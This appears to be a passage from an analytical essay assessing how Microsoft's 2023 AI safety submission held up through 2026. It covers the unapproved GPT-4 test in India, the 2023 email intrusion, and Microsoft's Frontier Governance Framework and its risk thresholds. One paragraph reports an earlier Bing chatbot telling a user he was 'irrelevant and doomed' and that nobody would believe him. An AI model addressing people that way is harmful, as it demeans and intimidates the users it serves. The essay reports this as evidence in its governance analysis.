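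*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies: Best Practice*, from the Futurum Group, was the most favorable assessment. The firm's analyst called Microsoft's approach "detailed and thorough", praised the safeguards around its use of OpenAI's technology, and recommended the pages on evaluation and red teaming to any business writing its own AI policy. That recommendation is sensible, but the praise deserves less weight. The analyst was writing for businesses that wanted to know whether they could safely buy Microsoft's products, and he did not compare Microsoft with its competitors or ask what its thresholds were. The Futurum Group also discloses that it works or has worked with many technology companies, including those mentioned in the article.

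The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* compared the policies without ranking them. It highlighted the dispute over open models, in which Meta argued that releasing its models openly would improve safety, while OpenAI, DeepMind and others preferred to monitor how people used theirs. The same issue reported that a new US executive order would require developers of certain powerful models to notify the federal government when training them and to share their safety test results. Microsoft had argued for rules of this kind.

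Later reviewers graded much more strictly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers twelve companies, calculates that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. A 75% score from 2023 is therefore not directly comparable with a score from 2025.

Gray had doubts about the whole exercise, including his own part in it. He wrote that there was not much to evaluate unless a company rejected the government's questions or gave an obviously foolish answer. For example, he doubted that the small differences between the companies' rewards for reported flaws mattered. He thought a meaningful comparison would have to look at what the companies had done and said elsewhere.

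## 2024 to 2026: how the document's claims held up

Microsoft said in its submission that the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran with OpenAI, reviewed frontier models before their first release, and that GPT-4 had gone through this process. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker have since reported that Microsoft tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had cleared it.

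### The India test

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, made the allegation in a New York Times article that June, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

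Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

Kokotajlo was partly repeating what colleagues had told him, so in 2024 it was reasonable to withhold judgement. The evidence has since become stronger. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about it from an employee after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it.

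In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told them the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that Microsoft has now confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, which reverses Shaw's denial.

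Microsoft's confirmation matters more than the number of articles, because the three news organisations may have relied on some of the same people. Madhyamam's account of it is second-hand, however, and its claim that the confirmation came after The New Yorker's article is less certain than the confirmation itself. Microsoft also seems to have confirmed only that the test took place. The claim that the test lacked clearance still comes from people at OpenAI.

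If they are right, the submission was misleading but perhaps not false. The board or its predecessor could have reviewed GPT-4 before the launch in February 2023, as Shaw said, and Microsoft could argue that a small test is not a release. But the people in India were ordinary search engine users, and Microsoft had written that a review came before any "downstream deployment" as well as a first release. Readers of the submission would not have guessed that members of the public might have used the model before it was reviewed.

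The Indian tests also make the Bing launch look less like a careful, gradual release. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India named Gupta had received hostile messages from an earlier version of the chatbot months before the launch. The chatbot told him he was "irrelevant and doomed" and that nobody would believe him if he complained. After a journalist had a similarly disturbing conversation in February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had already received such messages outside the lab. Semafor found that Microsoft had told reporters in 2023 that its chat tests in India began in late 2020 on "earlier models", so Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4. Either way, Microsoft had a warning and apparently did not act on it in time.

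According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This reflects badly on Altman but is mildly encouraging about the committee, which evidently did not approve everything put to it.

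The other episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced less than two weeks after Microsoft published the submission. According to Windows Central, Altman reportedly said in a message that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need the joint board's review. The company's lead counsel disputed this. Microsoft and OpenAI were supposed to have agreed on thresholds for when a review was necessary, so this disagreement suggests that the thresholds were unclear even to people with access to them.

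It is unclear whether the board still meets. Under Microsoft's current policy for dangerous capabilities, its own executives decide whether to release a model, and the joint board has no role. That policy mainly covers models Microsoft develops itself, so the board may still be reviewing OpenAI's.

### The 2023 email intrusion

The Leverhulme reviewers praised security more than any other part of the submission. Five months later, in spring 2024, a US government panel judged Microsoft's security in practice much more harshly. The panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated serious cyber incidents and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

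In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant it also worked for government and business accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. The company had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused an outage.

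The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, which it later found to be unsupported but did not correct until March 2024. That explanation was still on its website when Microsoft sent the UK government an account of its security. The panel concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

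Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the panel's report. Microsoft had already started the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to fix security problems, in November 2023. In May 2024 it expanded the programme and tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security.

The panel investigated cloud email, not model weights, so its findings don't show that anyone stole a model. They do show a limit of the submission. Microsoft had told the UK that it encrypted weights, monitored its systems and restricted access to its data centres. A company could do all of that and still forget to retire an old key, and no reader could have detected that weakness from a written description. The reviewers' rating of "excellent" was fair for the text but poor evidence of how well Microsoft would withstand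 an attack by a capable state.

### Reports, outside testers and licences

Microsoft kept its simplest promise, to publish a yearly report on how it governs AI. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) dates the first report to May 2024 and introduces the second, published in June 2025. The third followed on 1 September 2026, according to the list of posts on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* page. The gaps between reports were closer to 13 and 14 months than to 12, which hardly matters for a report of this kind.

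Microsoft's promise of outside red teaming is harder to assess. It covered only highly capable models that Microsoft might train itself, which were mostly hypothetical in 2023. But in August 2025 Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, a language model trained entirely by its own AI division, and it has since released other MAI models. Microsoft did not specify how capable a model had to be to qualify, so it could argue that the promise does not cover some or all of these models.

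Outside testing has increased since October 2023. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft has worked on evaluation with government institutes in the US, the UK, Australia and Singapore, and has launched an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities to expand research into priority risks. These arrangements give Microsoft the capacity it said in 2023 that it was building. Microsoft had also promised outside testing before release, but the arrangements do not establish that outside experts tested any particular MAI model before it was released.

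Microsoft's written rules have also become more flexible on this point. In its 2026 policy, Microsoft promises to involve qualified third parties in ways "appropriate to the risk profile of the model", which sometimes means only reviewing tests Microsoft has already run. Internal experts who are not developing the model decide whether to bring outsiders in. A review of internal tests can catch bad methods, but it is unlikely to find an attack that nobody at Microsoft thought of.

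Microsoft's position on licensing has become less definite. In September 2023 Smith told a Senate subcommittee that Microsoft supported a proposal by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley for licences under an independent oversight body. By July 2026 the US government had set up a voluntary review of models before release, through an executive order that Fortune (2026) describes as explicitly avoiding formal licensing. Smith told the magazine that the government lacked the tools it needed, but advised it not to be "heavy-handed".

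Smith sounded more urgent in October, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, Revell (2026) reports that he called for global regulation, including an emergency brake for developers and incident reporting. On the eve of a summit in Dublin, he asked for "real and effective safety standards" that the public could have confidence in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

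An emergency brake and incident reports are much weaker than a licence, which requires a developer to get permission before it acts. A company could install a brake and report its accidents without asking a regulator whether it may release a model. Smith may still favour licences, and he does not withdraw the idea in these remarks. But he no longer leads with it, even though he is still making the argument he used for it in 2023, that self-regulation is not enough.

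### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft published the scaling policy missing from its submission, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025 and revised it a year later. Microsoft traces the framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and fifteen other companies made in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises closely resemble items on the UK government's 2023 list, so the Bletchley request may have influenced Microsoft's policy indirectly, but Microsoft does not present the framework as a continuation of its submission.

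Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks, or standard tests, of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. It does this during training, after each main stage of training and before deployment, then at least every six months. It uses only difficult benchmarks, on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes cannot reveal a jump in ability.

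A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment of specific dangers. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it tools, training it further on the dangerous task, or having several copies work together. They also consider how much it adds to what people can already find or download. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, before taking safeguards into account. The scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is as follows.

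| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It does not answer questions about developing and delivering such attacks, or answers only with public information | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules |
| Medium | It gives some help to an existing expert, with doctoral-level training, in developing a known threat | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules |
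| High | It gives an expert meaningful help in developing and delivering a new threat, or gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science or engineering education, meaningful help with a known one | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | It gives an expert meaningful help in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one | Further review and safeguards |

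After adding safeguards, Microsoft assesses the model again, and the model must be rated low or medium risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide whether to release it. They receive a written case that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can.

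This supplies most of what the submission lacked. Microsoft has published thresholds, set consequences for reaching them, named who decides, and committed to a pause that covers development, which was outside the joint board's remit.

The thresholds are still loose by the UK government's suggested standard, under which different people with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed one. Two careful testers could easily disagree about whether help is "meaningful". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and that they adapt to different models. That is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of a company that has a commercial interest in releasing the model. The autonomy thresholds are easier to test because Microsoft partly defines them by how long a task would take a person. For example, a model reaches the high level if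 it can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days.

Microsoft's safeguards are least developed for the most dangerous models. For a model at the high level, Microsoft promises security sufficient against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. It does not claim that this would stop a state, and state-linked hackers carried out the 2023 email intrusion. For the critical level, it promises its strongest security but says this needs further work, and only suggests what it will "likely" include, such as tamper-resistant workstations. The Leverhulme reviewers had wanted a rule that nobody could access the weights without a second person's approval. Microsoft now limits access to certain teams, but its examples still do not include such a rule.

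#### What changed in 2026

The first version covered three dangers: the weapons in the table, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to do AI research. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour at scale. It has set no thresholds for either. It is still researching how to test for them before release and how much risk to accept, so a model cannot yet fail on either, as it can on weapons.

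Loss of control was among the main worries at Bletchley, but Microsoft's submission had almost nothing on it. The company has started to address the subject elsewhere. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code from Microsoft's AI division on keeping people in control of superintelligence, meant to guide its models from 2027. Such a code can give developers aims, but it does not replace a set level of ability at which they must stop.

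Some of the 2026 changes loosened the policy. In the first version, Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. Microsoft now repeats that assessment only when something material changes, such as customers becoming able to fine-tune the model, although the six-monthly screening continues. Microsoft also dropped a reference to automated monitoring of models' written reasoning.

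Microsoft has also changed how it decides which models to screen. In 2025, it screened models that it was optimising for frontier capabilities, along with any model whose main training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), a measure of the computation used. It now screens models covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act and newer statutes in California and New York. The policy probably covers more models than before, because the EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. Part of what Microsoft offered voluntarily is now tied to what the law requires.

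#### OpenAI's models

Microsoft describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development", meaning its own models. It screens another company's model only after substantial fine-tuning, which it defines as further training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so few products built on an OpenAI model would come near this limit. An OpenAI model that Microsoft merely offers to customers falls under Microsoft's general rules for responsible AI, and presumably under whatever remains of the joint board.

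GPT-4, the model at the centre of the submission, would not have been screened under the framework unless one of the laws brought it into scope. In 2023 Microsoft described a review for OpenAI's models but had almost no policy for its own. It now has a fairly detailed policy for its own models, but who can stop the release of an OpenAI model is about as unclear as it was then.

### SaferAI's score

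SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded Microsoft's framework in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It graded twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in established high-risk industries. Microsoft scored 18%, the median. It scored 7% on risk identification, which covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.

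SaferAI published the study in 2025, so it must have scored the first version of the framework. This matters most for the 7% score on risk identification, because in that version Microsoft wrote little more on the subject than that it continued to study a range of possible risks. The 2026 version describes open-ended red teaming, reviews of past incidents, and risk models that trace who might misuse a system, in what scenario, and which technical obstacles the system would help them overcome. A new assessment would probably give Microsoft more credit for risk identification, though still not much for loss of control and manipulation, where Microsoft has yet to decide how much risk is acceptable.

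Microsoft's policies did not get worse after 2023, although SaferAI's 18% is far below the 75% they received that year. The 75% covered all nine of the government's headings, including watermarking and research. SaferAI assessed only the policy for severe risks and judged it against the methods used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The two exercises overlap on capability scaling, where the 2023 submission was weakest and the framework is plainly better.
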